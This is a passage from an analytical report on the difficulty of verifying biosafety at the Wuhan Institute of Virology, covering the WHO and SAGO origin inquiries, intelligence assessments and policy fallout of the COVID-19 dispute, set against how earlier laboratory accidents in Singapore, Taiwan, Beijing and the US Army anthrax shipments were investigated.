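The embassy reported to Washington. NIAID could discuss Chen's findings internally, and one of its directors wrote that they needed to be shared "in some form or another". According to Rogin, the US government provided no extra help in response to the cables. Nobody published a later assessment of the shortage, which may have ended by the end of 2018 or got worse.

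The United States has a rule that could have led to inspections of the WIV. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) point out in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* that foreign laboratories doing US-funded research on select agents must meet American requirements, including site inspections and background checks. They ask how rigorously anyone enforced these requirements at the WIV. But the rule covers only listed pathogens, and the research that later caused the dispute was on bat relatives of the SARS virus, so the rule may never have applied.

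France's steering committee could have raised the matter if it had still been meeting. The French expert at the WIV presumably knew how many trained staff it had, but the French government has not published anything the expert reported.

There were also hints in public. In 2019 Yuan Zhiming, who headed the WIV's biosafety committee, wrote in a journal that most of China's high-level laboratories lacked specialised biosafety managers and engineers and had part-time researchers do this work (Birrell (2020), in *Wuhan expert’s concerns over lab safety*). In May 2020 he told the state newspaper China Daily that the design, construction and management of the WIV's BSL-4 laboratory had all followed "strict international requirements" (Zhang (2020), in *Virologist*). Both statements may be true, since a country's newest and best-funded laboratory can be better than most of its others, but a foreign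 government could not check.

By April 2020 the question about staffing had been open for more than two years. People who suspected a laboratory accident now treated it as evidence, and the WIV had little to show them in reply. Rogin reports that the institute had even removed its announcement of the March 2018 visit from its website, which must have increased suspicion.

Danielle Anderson, an Australian virologist and the only foreign scientist to have done research in the BSL-4 laboratory, is the best outside witness to the work there. Her last stay ended in November 2019. She told Bloomberg that she had seen nothing unusual and that a full investigation was needed. Her account is better evidence than a guided tour, but it exists because she happened to be there and was willing to talk to a reporter.

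### Which laboratories handled the coronaviruses

Most of this attention went to the BSL-4 laboratory, but Shi Zhengli, who leads the WIV's research on bat coronaviruses, has said that her group did its coronavirus work in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. Many journalists missed this. The South China Morning Post, in its otherwise careful report on the cables, placed the coronavirus research in the BSL-4 laboratory. A year later the newspaper reported that a lead WIV researcher had said the bat coronavirus work did not take place there.

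Virologists who defend the WIV's choice argue that it followed the rules and normal practice. Gras told Power that researchers usually study coronaviruses at BSL-3, and that using a BSL-4 laboratory would make little sense given the cost and time. He also told the Malaysian news agency Bernama that a level 2 pathogen does not need a BSL-3 laboratory. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses made people ill, and most bat samples yield only genetic sequences, not live virus. The principle of matching containment to risk is sound, as it is for HIV blood tests at BSL-2.

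Critics accept that China could set its own rules but think these were too lax. One of them, in an angry message quoted by Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of genetic engineering, refuses to believe that the containment was appropriate. Critics worry mainly about BSL-2, which does not require the airlock and inward airflow of BSL-3. If a worker breathed in a virus that caused only a mild cough, perhaps nobody would notice.

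The critics have the better argument about growing live viruses that can use ACE2. The WIV's results, which the American diplomats found so valuable, showed that some bat viruses could attach to human cells. Researchers cannot know that a newly discovered virus is harmless to people before they work with it, so the lack of known illness is a weak reason for choosing BSL-2. The defenders are right that BSL-3 would add cost but little safety for sequencing, or for work on samples in which staff have already killed the virus, and neither conclusion depends on where COVID-19 came from.

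An inspector would therefore have needed to know which experiments took place at which level and whether the risk assessment for each was sound, and would have had no binding international rule to compare them with. Even a perfect inspection of the BSL-4 laboratory would not have answered these questions. Gras, who put the chance of a leak from the WIV at zero, had supervised the construction of the BSL-4 building but was much less of an authority on the other laboratories, where the coronavirus work took place. Rogin also raised concerns about a BSL-2 laboratory at a different institution, the Wuhan Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which neither the French agreement nor the American visits covered. Because the BWC's Form A covers BSL-4 laboratories and hardly any others, China could have filled it in completely without mentioning the rooms where Shi's group worked.

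## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, where the WIV studied bat coronaviruses, and no foreign government could tell how safely it did this work. Accusations began within weeks, and in March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to the city. At the end of April, President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from the WIV. Neither government published anything that would have let outsiders check its claim.

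WHO has since tried twice to find out where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came from. China cooperated with the first attempt on terms that did not include a check of its laboratories, and refused much of what WHO asked for in the second.

### How WHO and China agreed on a study

In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an international inquiry and suggested giving WHO's investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. The next month China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley. China said the duties resulted from a pricing investigation that had begun in 2018, but other governments would almost certainly have noticed how soon they followed Morrison's call.

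In May 2020 the World Health Assembly agreed to much less than Morrison had suggested. It asked WHO to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from, and the route by which it reached people. The Assembly did not ask WHO to investigate laboratories, and it gave WHO no right to enter them.

WHO then had to negotiate the details with China. According to *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, two WHO experts held 16 meetings with Chinese experts in July and early August 2020. At their request, they also had a video conference with Shi Zhengli's coronavirus group at the WIV. WHO won the right to choose the foreign scientists, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus* notes. But the first phase would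 consist of short-term studies, many of which Chinese teams had done or started before the foreign scientists arrived.

The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members and worked from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international members spent the first two weeks in quarantine, where they met their Chinese colleagues by video. They then had about a week for site visits, which included hospitals, markets, disease control centres and the WIV.

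### The visit to the WIV

On 3 February the team spent about three and a half hours at the WIV, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Interesting day’ for WHO Covid-19 team at China’s Wuhan virology lab*. The team's notes are in the annexes to its report, WHO (2021). Yuan Zhiming, director of the BSL-4 laboratory, showed the team round it, and Shi gave a long talk on her research. Wang Yanyi, the head of the WIV, asked the team to support the institute's application to become an official WHO partner laboratory, which was awkward because the team was supposed to be neutral about the WIV.

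The visitors asked sensible questions and got reassuring answers:

| Question | Answer from WIV staff |
|---|---|
| Had anyone been ill? | There were no unusual respiratory infections in the previous year |
| Had staff caught SARS-CoV-2? | Blood samples that Shi's group gave in April 2019 and March 2020 had no antibodies |
| Had anyone audited the laboratory in response to the accusations? | Outside auditors came every year and had found no problems |
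| Why was a database of virus samples offline? | It was a spreadsheet, and hackers had attacked it more than 3,000 times |
| Did the WIV have the virus before the outbreak? | It had grown three SARS-like viruses, none closely related to SARS-CoV-2 |

All of these answers may be true. Most referred to something the visitors could have checked, such as an audit report, test results or the spreadsheet itself, but the notes contain no record of the visitors receiving any of these. WHO's smallpox inspectors, by contrast, read such records themselves.

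As far as the notes show, the tour also left out the BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms where Shi's group did its coronavirus work.

The Washington Examiner's *WHO team leader admits no ‘hard facts or detailed data’ received from Wuhan lab* quotes Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the mission, as saying afterwards that his team had not audited any laboratory, so "we don't really have hard facts or detailed data" on the laboratories' work. But nobody had asked the team to carry out an audit. Most of its members were specialists in epidemiology, virology or animal health, and none was listed as holding a post in laboratory inspection.

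### A member who had worked with the WIV

One of the visitors was Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that studied wildlife diseases. He led the international side of the working group on animals and the environment. Chatham House, introducing him at an online event in 2021, called him a long-term research collaborator of scientists at the WIV. During the visit, the WIV named EcoHealth Alliance as its American partner, with funding from NIH and the US aid agency.

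He knew more about bat coronaviruses in China than almost anyone else outside the country, and his contacts probably made the visit easier. But if research at the WIV had started the pandemic, he might have helped to plan or fund that research. An assessor in that position cannot reassure a sceptic, however honest he is. WHO chose the foreign members, so this was WHO's mistake and not one that China forced on it.

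### The "extremely unlikely" verdict

The joint team rated four explanations on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely" (WHO, 2021). It rated spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from the original animal host "possible to likely", spread through frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team proposed follow-up research on every explanation except a laboratory accident.

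Ben Embarek told reporters that the members had debated the ratings until they reached a consensus, according to Health Policy Watch. Half of the members were Chinese, and several of those were officials. In August 2021, Ben Embarek told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to include the laboratory explanation only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

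The team gave several reasons for its verdict on laboratories. There was no record of a closely related virus in any laboratory before December 2019. The Wuhan laboratories that worked with coronaviruses had well-managed BSL-3 or BSL-4 facilities, and their staff had reported no suspicious illness and tested negative for antibodies. Almost all of this information came from the laboratories themselves, and the team's reference to BSL-3 and BSL-4 facilities left out the work done at BSL-2. As a point in favour of a laboratory origin, the team noted that the Wuhan Center for Disease Control and Prevention had moved its laboratory on 2 December 2019 to a site near the Huanan market, where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. The centre said the move had caused no incidents and that it had not stored or worked on coronaviruses.

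The team's verdict on a laboratory accident looks worse when compared with its rating for frozen food. It rated the frozen-food explanation two steps higher than a laboratory accident, even though it admitted that infection from frozen products would have been "extraordinary in 2019", when the virus was not circulating widely. Chinese officials favoured the frozen-food explanation because it meant the virus could have come from abroad.

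WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, questioned the report's verdict the day it came out. "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," he told member states, and he offered to send more missions with specialists (UN News' *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (2021)). The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and 11 other governments issued a joint statement the same day, complaining of delays and a lack of access to original data.

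The team claimed more than it knew about the laboratories. This gave China a document to cite against any further inquiry and gave critics a reason to distrust WHO. The team could have written that it had no basis for judging the laboratories, which would have been accurate and left room for a second visit.

### The refusal of audits and the demand to inspect Fort Detrick

On 16 July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase of research, which would include audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area of the first cases. He also said there had been a premature push to rule out a laboratory accident. Six days later Zeng Yixin, the deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, saying it showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science.

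China had some reasonable grounds for objecting. It had hosted the mission and signed a report that rated an accident extremely unlikely, and WHO's leader was now reopening the question. President Biden had also given American intelligence agencies 90 days, from late May, to report on the origin. Chinese officials could expect a rival to use anything embarrassing that the auditors found, even if it had nothing to do with COVID-19. Most laboratories have some incomplete training records or overdue repairs, as the CDC's smallpox laboratory did. A government might therefore refuse an audit even if its laboratory had not caused the pandemic, and a government with something to hide would refuse too, so outsiders could learn very little from the refusal about what had happened.

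In August Chen Xu, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote to Tedros that if WHO still wanted to investigate laboratories, it should look at Fort Detrick and the University of North Carolina. Fort Detrick, in Maryland, houses the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, and the university had a leading coronavirus research group. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that 25 million people had signed its petition for an investigation at Fort Detrick.

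No evidence connects Fort Detrick with COVID-19. Chinese officials pointed out that the CDC had stopped work on select agents at the army institute there in the summer of 2019, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater. The regulator had found a fault, acted on it and allowed the public to learn about it. This should have counted in the American system's favour, but it gave China something specific to complain about. Foreign critics of the WIV had no comparable findings from a Chinese regulator to cite.

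The counter-demand could have started a bargain like the exchange of visits with Moscow in the early 1990s, which included Fort Detrick. But neither China nor the United States offered to open its own laboratories if the other did. China seems to have made the demand mainly to show that the Americans would not accept such an audit either.

The Chinese authorities meanwhile treated the matter as closed. In September 2021 they publicised Xinhua's chronicle of how they had helped the WHO mission. The National Health Commission's *COVID chronicle outlining WHO mission published* (2021) describes the WIV as the centre of the "so-called laboratory leak conspiracy theory".

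### What SAGO asked for

WHO made its second attempt through SAGO, a group of 27 scientists that it set up in November 2021 to advise on the origins of new pathogens. SAGO met 52 times and published its conclusions on 27 June 2025 as WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

SAGO was better equipped than the 2021 team to assess a laboratory. Its members included a Canadian government biosafety inspector and the manager of a Swiss BSL-3 laboratory. It also worked with WHO's advisory group on biosafety to list what an investigation should cover, including staff interviews, inventories, risk assessments and sickness records. But SAGO lacked access, and the table shows what happened to the main requests it and WHO made.

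| Government | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from patients in January and February 2020 | Not released |
| China | The species, numbers and sources of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and any tests at the farms that supplied them | Not provided |
| China | Audits, biosafety documents, staff health records and interviews at the WIV and the Wuhan Center for Disease Control and Prevention | Refused |
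| United States | The data behind its intelligence assessments | Not granted |
| Germany | The data behind its intelligence assessment | Germany replied that its report was not finished |

SAGO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not say when, where or how. It had too little information to confirm or rule out a laboratory accident. In the statement that accompanied the report, Tedros said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025).

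Not everyone in the group accepted this. Maria Guzman of Cuba signed, but a footnote records that she disagreed with including the laboratory explanation at all. Carlos Morel, a Brazilian member, resigned two weeks before publication and asked SAGO not to list him as an author. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia also asked it to leave their names off. SAGO did not publish these four members' reasons. The Chinese member worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also runs the WIV, and he was unlikely to sign a report that criticised his government for withholding data.

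Six of SAGO's 27 members had been on the first mission's joint team in 2021, including the Chinese and Russian members who later withdrew their names. SAGO therefore had first-hand knowledge of the visit, but some members were reviewing their own work. They were at least willing to abandon the "extremely unlikely" verdict.

Two months earlier, in a white paper of April 2025, the Chinese government had declared its part of the search for the origin finished and proposed similar investigations in other countries that had done coronavirus research. It again blamed imported frozen goods. SAGO found no new evidence for this in the white paper. A Chinese survey had taken more than 55 million samples from frozen products and packaging between July 2020 and July 2021, when the virus was common in much of the world, and only 1,455 tested positive. But SAGO agreed with China that the search should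 extend to other countries, and recommended following up any evidence about laboratories there that had worked on coronaviruses before December 2019.

SAGO's first term ended in October 2025, and WHO has called for new members. Of the original 27 members, 23 explained their position in *COVID's origins* (2026), published in *Nature* in February. They repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that certainty would need more data. They wrote the article because politicisation and speculation about the origin showed "no signs of abating".

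### The scientific evidence

Most scientists agree that SARS-CoV-2 descends from a bat virus. The closest known relative, found in Laos, shares 96.8% of its genome. The next closest, RaTG13, shares 96.1% and was in a sample at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Differences of this size take decades to evolve, so neither virus can be the direct source of the pandemic. The dispute is about how some closer relative, which nobody has found, reached people in Wuhan.

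The evidence for an animal origin centres on the Huanan market. About a third of the 174 known patients who fell ill in 2019 had a link to it, and many of the others lived nearby. This pattern could partly reflect how doctors identified cases, because an early definition of the disease made it easier to count patients who had been to the market.

Swabs from the market are more informative. Of 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment, 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive swabs came from stalls that also had genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch the virus. SAGO considers this the most compelling evidence for an animal source. But it does not prove that a raccoon dog was infected, since a sick stallholder could have left the virus there.

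Chinese officials tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all were negative. But SAGO's list of the species tested includes stray cats, rats and rabbits, and not raccoon dogs. Traders had probably removed many of the animals before anyone could test them. The SARS investigation had gone much better. After a new human case in late 2003, officials tested animals at a Guangdong market as they destroyed them, and found the SARS virus in 14 of 18.

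Two slightly different lineages of SARS-CoV-2 also appeared early in the outbreak. Some researchers conclude from this that the virus jumped to people at least twice, which would be easier to explain by a group of infected animals than by one laboratory accident. SAGO found this persuasive, but other scientists dispute the calculations behind it.

The case for a laboratory accident starts with the distance between Wuhan and the virus's closest known relatives, which live in bats more than 1,000 km away, in southern China and Laos. The WIV had brought thousands of samples to the city. It told the 2021 team that it had been building recombinant viruses, which combine parts of different bat viruses, and testing some in mice. Laboratory accidents had happened before, including escapes of SARS.

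Much of the argument is about the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike protein that helps it enter human cells. None of the virus's closest known relatives has one. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, the WIV and American partners asked a US defence research agency to fund a project that included inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency turned them down, and nobody has shown that they did the work anyway. SAGO points out that more distantly related coronaviruses acquired similar sites naturally, and that SARS-CoV-2 could have done the same.

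The US government has also said that several WIV researchers fell ill in the autumn of 2019. Their symptoms were consistent with both COVID-19 and common seasonal illnesses, so their illnesses are weak evidence without medical records or blood tests.

The published evidence favours the animal explanation, which is supported by physical traces from a particular market. But each explanation predicts evidence that nobody outside China has been able to look for. A laboratory accident might have left signs in notebooks, freezers or sickness records, and an animal origin might have left signs of infection on the farms that supplied the market. How far someone should trust the published evidence depends on how likely they think it is that this unexamined evidence would change the conclusion.

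China has been secretive about both the WIV and the market, so its secrecy gives outsiders no reason to prefer either explanation, though some people treat it as a sign of guilt about the WIV. Two residents told the 2021 team that they had never seen live animals on sale at the market, but researchers who had surveyed the trade between May 2017 and November 2019 later listed 38 live species, including raccoon dogs. Selling wild animals at such markets was illegal, so local officials had their own reasons to keep quiet. The genetic data from the market swabs became available only in 2023, three years after officials took the samples.

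### What the intelligence agencies concluded

American intelligence agencies have studied the same question since 2020 without agreeing. A "low confidence" judgement is based on information that is limited, unreliable or open to several interpretations. The table combines SAGO's summary of the reports from 2021 and 2023 with the later CIA and German assessments.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
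|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Undecided until January 2025, then laboratory | Low |
| One other American agency | Undecided | – |
| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | Laboratory | 80 to 95% probability |

In 2021 the FBI was the only American agency that favoured a laboratory accident. The Department of Energy and the CIA have since joined it, and no agency has moved the other way. These shifts are weak evidence for a laboratory origin. The Department of Energy and the FBI gave different reasons for their conclusions. The CIA announced its change two days after the Senate confirmed a new director, John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation. The CIA's review had begun under his predecessor and reportedly used no new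 intelligence, and the agency said it still considered both explanations plausible.

The German figure became public in March 2025, when the newspapers Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the BND had reached it in 2020. The chancellor's office had kept it secret for almost five years. A probability of 80 to 95% sounds much firmer than the American "low confidence", but without the data nobody can tell whether the BND knew more or was less cautious.

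The agencies agree on more than their main conclusions suggest. All the American agencies judged that the virus was not a biological weapon, and by 2023 almost all thought it had not been genetically engineered. They had found no direct evidence that an accident had occurred at a Wuhan laboratory or that any laboratory there had held the virus before the pandemic.

Intelligence agencies can't publish all their evidence without exposing their sources, which makes them a poor substitute for inspectors. The United States and Germany asked others to accept their conclusions without being able to check them, which is what they criticised China for doing. SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, declined to rely on either country's conclusions.

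### The political and legal consequences

American restrictions on research funding were the measures most directly connected to doubts about the WIV. NIH had asked for copies of the WIV's laboratory notebooks and never received them. In September 2023 the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth Alliance for five. Both actions were responses to a failure to provide evidence and did not depend on where COVID-19 came from.

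President Trump went much further in an executive order of 5 May 2025, which directed federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, in China and other "countries of concern". The ban also covers any country whose oversight is too weak to ensure that laboratories meet American standards. This second test is reasonable in principle, but officials will have to judge oversight from documents or the country's reputation, and a well-run laboratory in a distrusted country has no obvious way to show that it meets the standards.

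The American withdrawal from WHO had less to do with laboratories. Trump first gave notice in July 2020, when his main complaint was that WHO had been too deferential to China at the start of the pandemic. Biden cancelled that withdrawal. Trump ordered a new one on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The new order cited WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American payments compared with China's. The failed mission of 2021 probably strengthened the complaint about independence, but Trump had first tried to leave six months before the mission began. The withdrawal weakened the one organisation that was still asking China for its laboratory records.

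The lawsuits between Missouri and Chinese parties have even less to do with laboratory safety, and neither has produced an audit or a laboratory notebook. Missouri sued China, the WIV and others in April 2020. American courts dismissed most of its claims, including those about the release of the virus, because foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits. They allowed only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim. In December 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced that the WIV, its parent academy and the city of Wuhan had sued the state in a Chinese court for about $50 billion, alleging that it had damaged their reputations.

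In April 2025 the US government replaced its COVID-19 information site with *Lab Leak* (The White House, 2025), a page supporting the laboratory explanation. The page makes five main claims. An inspector with access to records could test two of them, that the WIV did risky research at inadequate biosafety levels and that its researchers fell ill in 2019. Two others go further than the evidence. The page says the virus has a feature "not found in nature", but other coronaviruses have furin cleavage sites. It also says all cases stem from a single introduction into humans, which SAGO's reading of the early lineages contradicts. The fifth claim is that evidence of a natural origin would already have surfaced, but this assumes that someone has searched the farms and published the results. China issued its white paper 12 days after the page appeared.

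The dispute intensified again in July 2026. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, attributes this to the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID when it was helping to fund coronavirus research at the WIV. The White House accused him of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). But this accusation was already on the White House page, which officials had last changed in August 2025. The renewed dispute was mostly about whether American officials had misled the public, which Chinese records would not settle.

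### How much of the conflict came from the laboratory

If the WIV had opened its records in 2020 and they had been clean, the United States would probably not have barred it from funding, and the May 2025 order might have been narrower. Missouri would still have had its claim about masks. Trump would probably still have left WHO, since he also objected to its cost and its attitude to China. The United States and China had been fighting a trade war since 2018, and each had domestic reasons to blame the other for the pandemic.

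Rivalry also made the doubts about the laboratory much harder to resolve. By the time anyone proposed an audit, the outbreak was more than 18 months old and both governments had taken public positions. Even if China had agreed, many Americans would have suspected it of altering the records, and China would have distrusted the auditors. Inspection reports written before December 2019 by people both sides accepted would have answered some of the questions about training, containment and sick staff before the answers mattered politically, though they could not have proved where the virus came from.

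Those questions still matter for the WIV's current work. In 2025 researchers described a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter human cells through ACE2, as SARS-CoV-2 does. They had grown it in what they called a "BSL-2 plus" laboratory, with the approval of the WIV's own biosafety committee. SAGO recommends that countries consider putting such viruses in a higher risk group, but no outside body can check the committee's risk assessment.

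## How other disputes over laboratories ended

The argument over the WIV has lasted more than six years, but governments have settled some other disputes about laboratories within months. When SARS escaped from an institute in Beijing in 2004, for example, the Chinese government let WHO's experts in, acknowledged a leak and removed the officials in charge.

### SARS in Singapore and Taiwan

WHO declared SARS under control on 5 July 2003. Any new case after that was likely to attract attention, and a laboratory was one of the first places to look for its source.

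The first patient was a 27-year-old doctoral student in Singapore. He worked on West Nile virus at the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory, on 23 August and fell ill three days later. Tests for SARS came back positive on 8 September. Within a week the health ministry had appointed an 11-member panel under Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert from WHO (Singapore Ministry of Health, *Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety*, 2003). Four members were international experts, including two from the CDC.

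The panel's full report, which a Chinese-language blog has reproduced, considers three explanations. The student might have carried the virus since the epidemic, caught it from someone else, or caught it in the laboratory. His antibodies had appeared only during this illness, which counted against the first explanation. One colleague had recently been ill too, but had no SARS antibodies. In support of the third explanation, CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection* reports that the West Nile sample the student had handled contained SARS virus, and that the virus from his body was nearly identical to the laboratory's strain.

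The genetic evidence mattered because the laboratory's records were so poor. They showed that live SARS virus had been in the room two days before his visit, but not whether it was there on the day he came.

Singapore published the full report about two weeks after the diagnosis, according to WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003). The panel had also inspected other laboratories, including one at Singapore's defence research organisation, where it found no significant problems. Governments are usually most reluctant to show foreigners their defence laboratories, so this was an unusually open response to a single infection.

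The Environmental Health Institute normally studied insect-borne diseases such as dengue, but it had agreed to grow live SARS virus during the epidemic to help researchers develop diagnostic kits (Singapore Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003)). After the report, the institute stopped all BSL-3 work until it had fixed the faults.

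Singapore's review panel asked for a national law, regular audits, and certification of both laboratories' structure and their working procedures (Singapore Ministry of Health, *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety*, 2003). The new law came into force in January 2006 (Singapore Ministry of Health, *About BATA*). The government also had a commercial reason to act, because it wanted the country to become a centre for biomedical research.

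In December 2003 a 44-year-old scientist at Taiwan's National Defense University caught SARS, probably in Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory (*Confirmed SARS case in research laboratory in Taiwan*, 2003). Local health experts thought he was exposed on 5 December. Two days later he flew to a conference in Singapore, and he felt ill only after he got home on 10 December, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*.

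Nobody caught SARS from the infected Taiwanese researcher, but Singapore ordered 70 of his contacts into home quarantine, CIDRAP News' *Taiwanese SARS researcher infected* (2003) reported. Singapore had no say in how the Taiwanese laboratory worked but had to deal with the consequences of its accident.

After a laboratory infection, Taiwan suspended work on growing SARS virus until it had approved the laboratories' biosafety. According to Wu, Lee and Wu's *Audit Report for Laboratories of Biosafety Level 3 and Higher in Taiwan*, the infection also prompted routine on-site inspections of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories from 2005.

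### The Beijing outbreak of 2004

The accident in Beijing was more serious because the virus spread outside the laboratory. On 25 March 2004 a postgraduate student at the National Institute of Virology, part of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, fell ill. She infected her mother, who had cared for her and later died, and a 20-year-old hospital nurse, who infected five more people (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006, in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*).

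Doctors treated the nurse for a lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis. She tested positive for SARS antibodies only on 21 April. The health ministry informed WHO on 22 April and closed the institute on 23 April. By then a second researcher was ill. Health officials quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui, the student's home province, and nobody fell ill after 19 April. Blood tests later found SARS antibodies in two other researchers at the institute who had been ill in early February, which brought the total to 11 cases.

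The ministry asked WHO for help (WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*). Members of a joint team entered the institute in protective clothing on 30 April and again on 4 May. Chinese investigators took many samples, which WHO's SARS laboratory in Hong Kong also analysed (*Disease Outbreak News*, 2004).

The most likely cause was a failure to kill the virus. Staff in the institute's BSL-3 laboratory had treated live SARS virus with two detergents for 30 minutes on ice, and other researchers then used it in an ordinary laboratory. Nobody had tested whether the treatment worked. The two researchers who fell ill in the spring had not entered the BSL-3 laboratory that year. A virus fragment from the student's mother closely matched a strain used in the ordinary laboratory.

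A recent review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counts the Beijing infections as four escapes from a BSL-3 laboratory. This is misleading if the investigators were right. The laboratory's staff probably sent out live virus that they believed was dead, so the airlocks and filters may have worked perfectly.

China was less open than Singapore. Seven Chinese experts led the investigation, some of them from the Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the institute. WHO did not receive all the details and said that other explanations "cannot be fully excluded" (Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004)). A WHO expert who had visited China said publicly that practices in the institute's lower-level laboratories had "room for improvement" (Bulletin of the World Health Organization's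 *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (2004)).

Still, the main finding would have embarrassed any government, and WHO broadly supported it. The ministry released its report on 1 July. That week the director of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention and one of his deputies resigned, and the ministry removed the head of the virology institute, his deputy and the head of the department where the infected researchers had worked. Jia (2004) reported that senior officials of a Chinese research institute had never before lost their jobs over management failures. The government was also drafting the laboratory regulations that it issued later that year.

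Liang and colleagues wrote two years later that the outbreak came from a "lab leak", which they blamed on poor management and broken rules. Liang Wannian was then deputy head of Beijing's health bureau. In 2021 he led the Chinese side of the joint study with WHO that rated a laboratory origin of COVID-19 "extremely unlikely".

### Why China reacted differently in 2020

The Chinese government would have found it very hard to deny the 2004 accident. Doctors already knew the SARS virus and had tests for it. The virus was not known to be spreading anywhere else, and two of the patients worked at an institute that had been experimenting with it. In 2020 the COVID-19 virus was new, nobody had shown that any laboratory held it, and no laboratory worker was confirmed to have caught it at work. A natural origin at a market was also entirely plausible.

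Admitting the truth also did China little harm in 2004. One person had died, the outbreak was over within weeks, and five officials lost their posts. WHO praised China for controlling the outbreak quickly. The government also had a reputation to repair, because it had concealed the scale of the SARS epidemic the year before and then dismissed its health minister. An admission in 2020 would have made China responsible for a pandemic that was killing people in almost every country, when the American president was already blaming China and Missouri was suing it for damages.

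These reasons would have affected an innocent government as well as a guilty one, so the contrast with 2004 is weak evidence about the origin of COVID-19. It does show that Chinese secrecy about laboratories can vary.

Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in a book chapter also called *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, argue that the historical record is skewed in a similar way. Small accidents may go unnoticed. After a major outbreak, those responsible have strong incentives to hide their part in it, and false accusations are easy to make. The known cases therefore tend to be of intermediate severity, to have occurred in more open countries, and to involve pathogens for which there was no believable natural explanation. The SARS escapes fit most of this description. They show that governments can investigate a small accident together, but are poor evidence of how a government would respond to a catastrophic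 one.

### The live anthrax at Osan

The US Army made much the same mistake as the Beijing institute, on a larger scale. For years its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out anthrax spores for developing and testing detection equipment. Dugway irradiated the spores to kill them, tested a small portion of each batch for growth and shipped the rest as harmless. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples.

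The Pentagon made the mistake public within days. One of the recipients was Osan Air Base in South Korea, where the US military had used a sample in a training exercise. Up to 22 people there might have been exposed. They received precautionary treatment and none fell ill, and staff destroyed the sample. A Pentagon review that July found live spores in about half the supposedly dead batches in Dugway's stock. It concluded that Dugway's tests were not good enough to detect surviving spores, and that no validated common standard existed for killing them. By then the list of recipients included laboratories in seven foreign countries.

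South Korea had a particular grievance because the US military had not told its government about the shipment. The rules at the time did not require notice for material that was supposed to be dead. The US defense secretary, Ash Carter, apologised to his South Korean counterpart within days, but many South Koreans wanted to know what else the Americans had brought in.

The two governments could already discuss this in a joint committee that handles problems under the agreement governing American forces in South Korea. In July 2015 they set up a joint working group, which visited the laboratory at Osan in August and reported in December.

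The working group found no continuing danger to the public, but it also found that the American account had been wrong. The US military had brought dead anthrax samples to its Yongsan base in Seoul 15 times between 2009 and 2014, although the US command had said that the Osan exercise was the first of its kind. The April 2015 delivery to Osan had also included a sample of plague bacteria. Publishing these embarrassing facts made the inquiry more believable than a simple statement that all was well would have been.

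The governments also agreed that when American forces bring in an inactivated sample of a dangerous pathogen, they must now tell the South Korean government what it is, how much there is, who is sending and receiving it, why they need it and how it will travel. Either side can ask for a joint assessment.

The rule addresses South Korea's complaint about secrecy, but it would not have prevented the accident. Dugway believed the spores were dead, so a notice in April 2015 would have described them as dead. Only better testing at Dugway could have caught the mistake, and South Korea had to rely on the United States to improve it. The rule also requires notice but not permission, which some South Koreans found inadequate. Campaigners in the port city of Busan protested against the American biodefence programme there for years afterwards.

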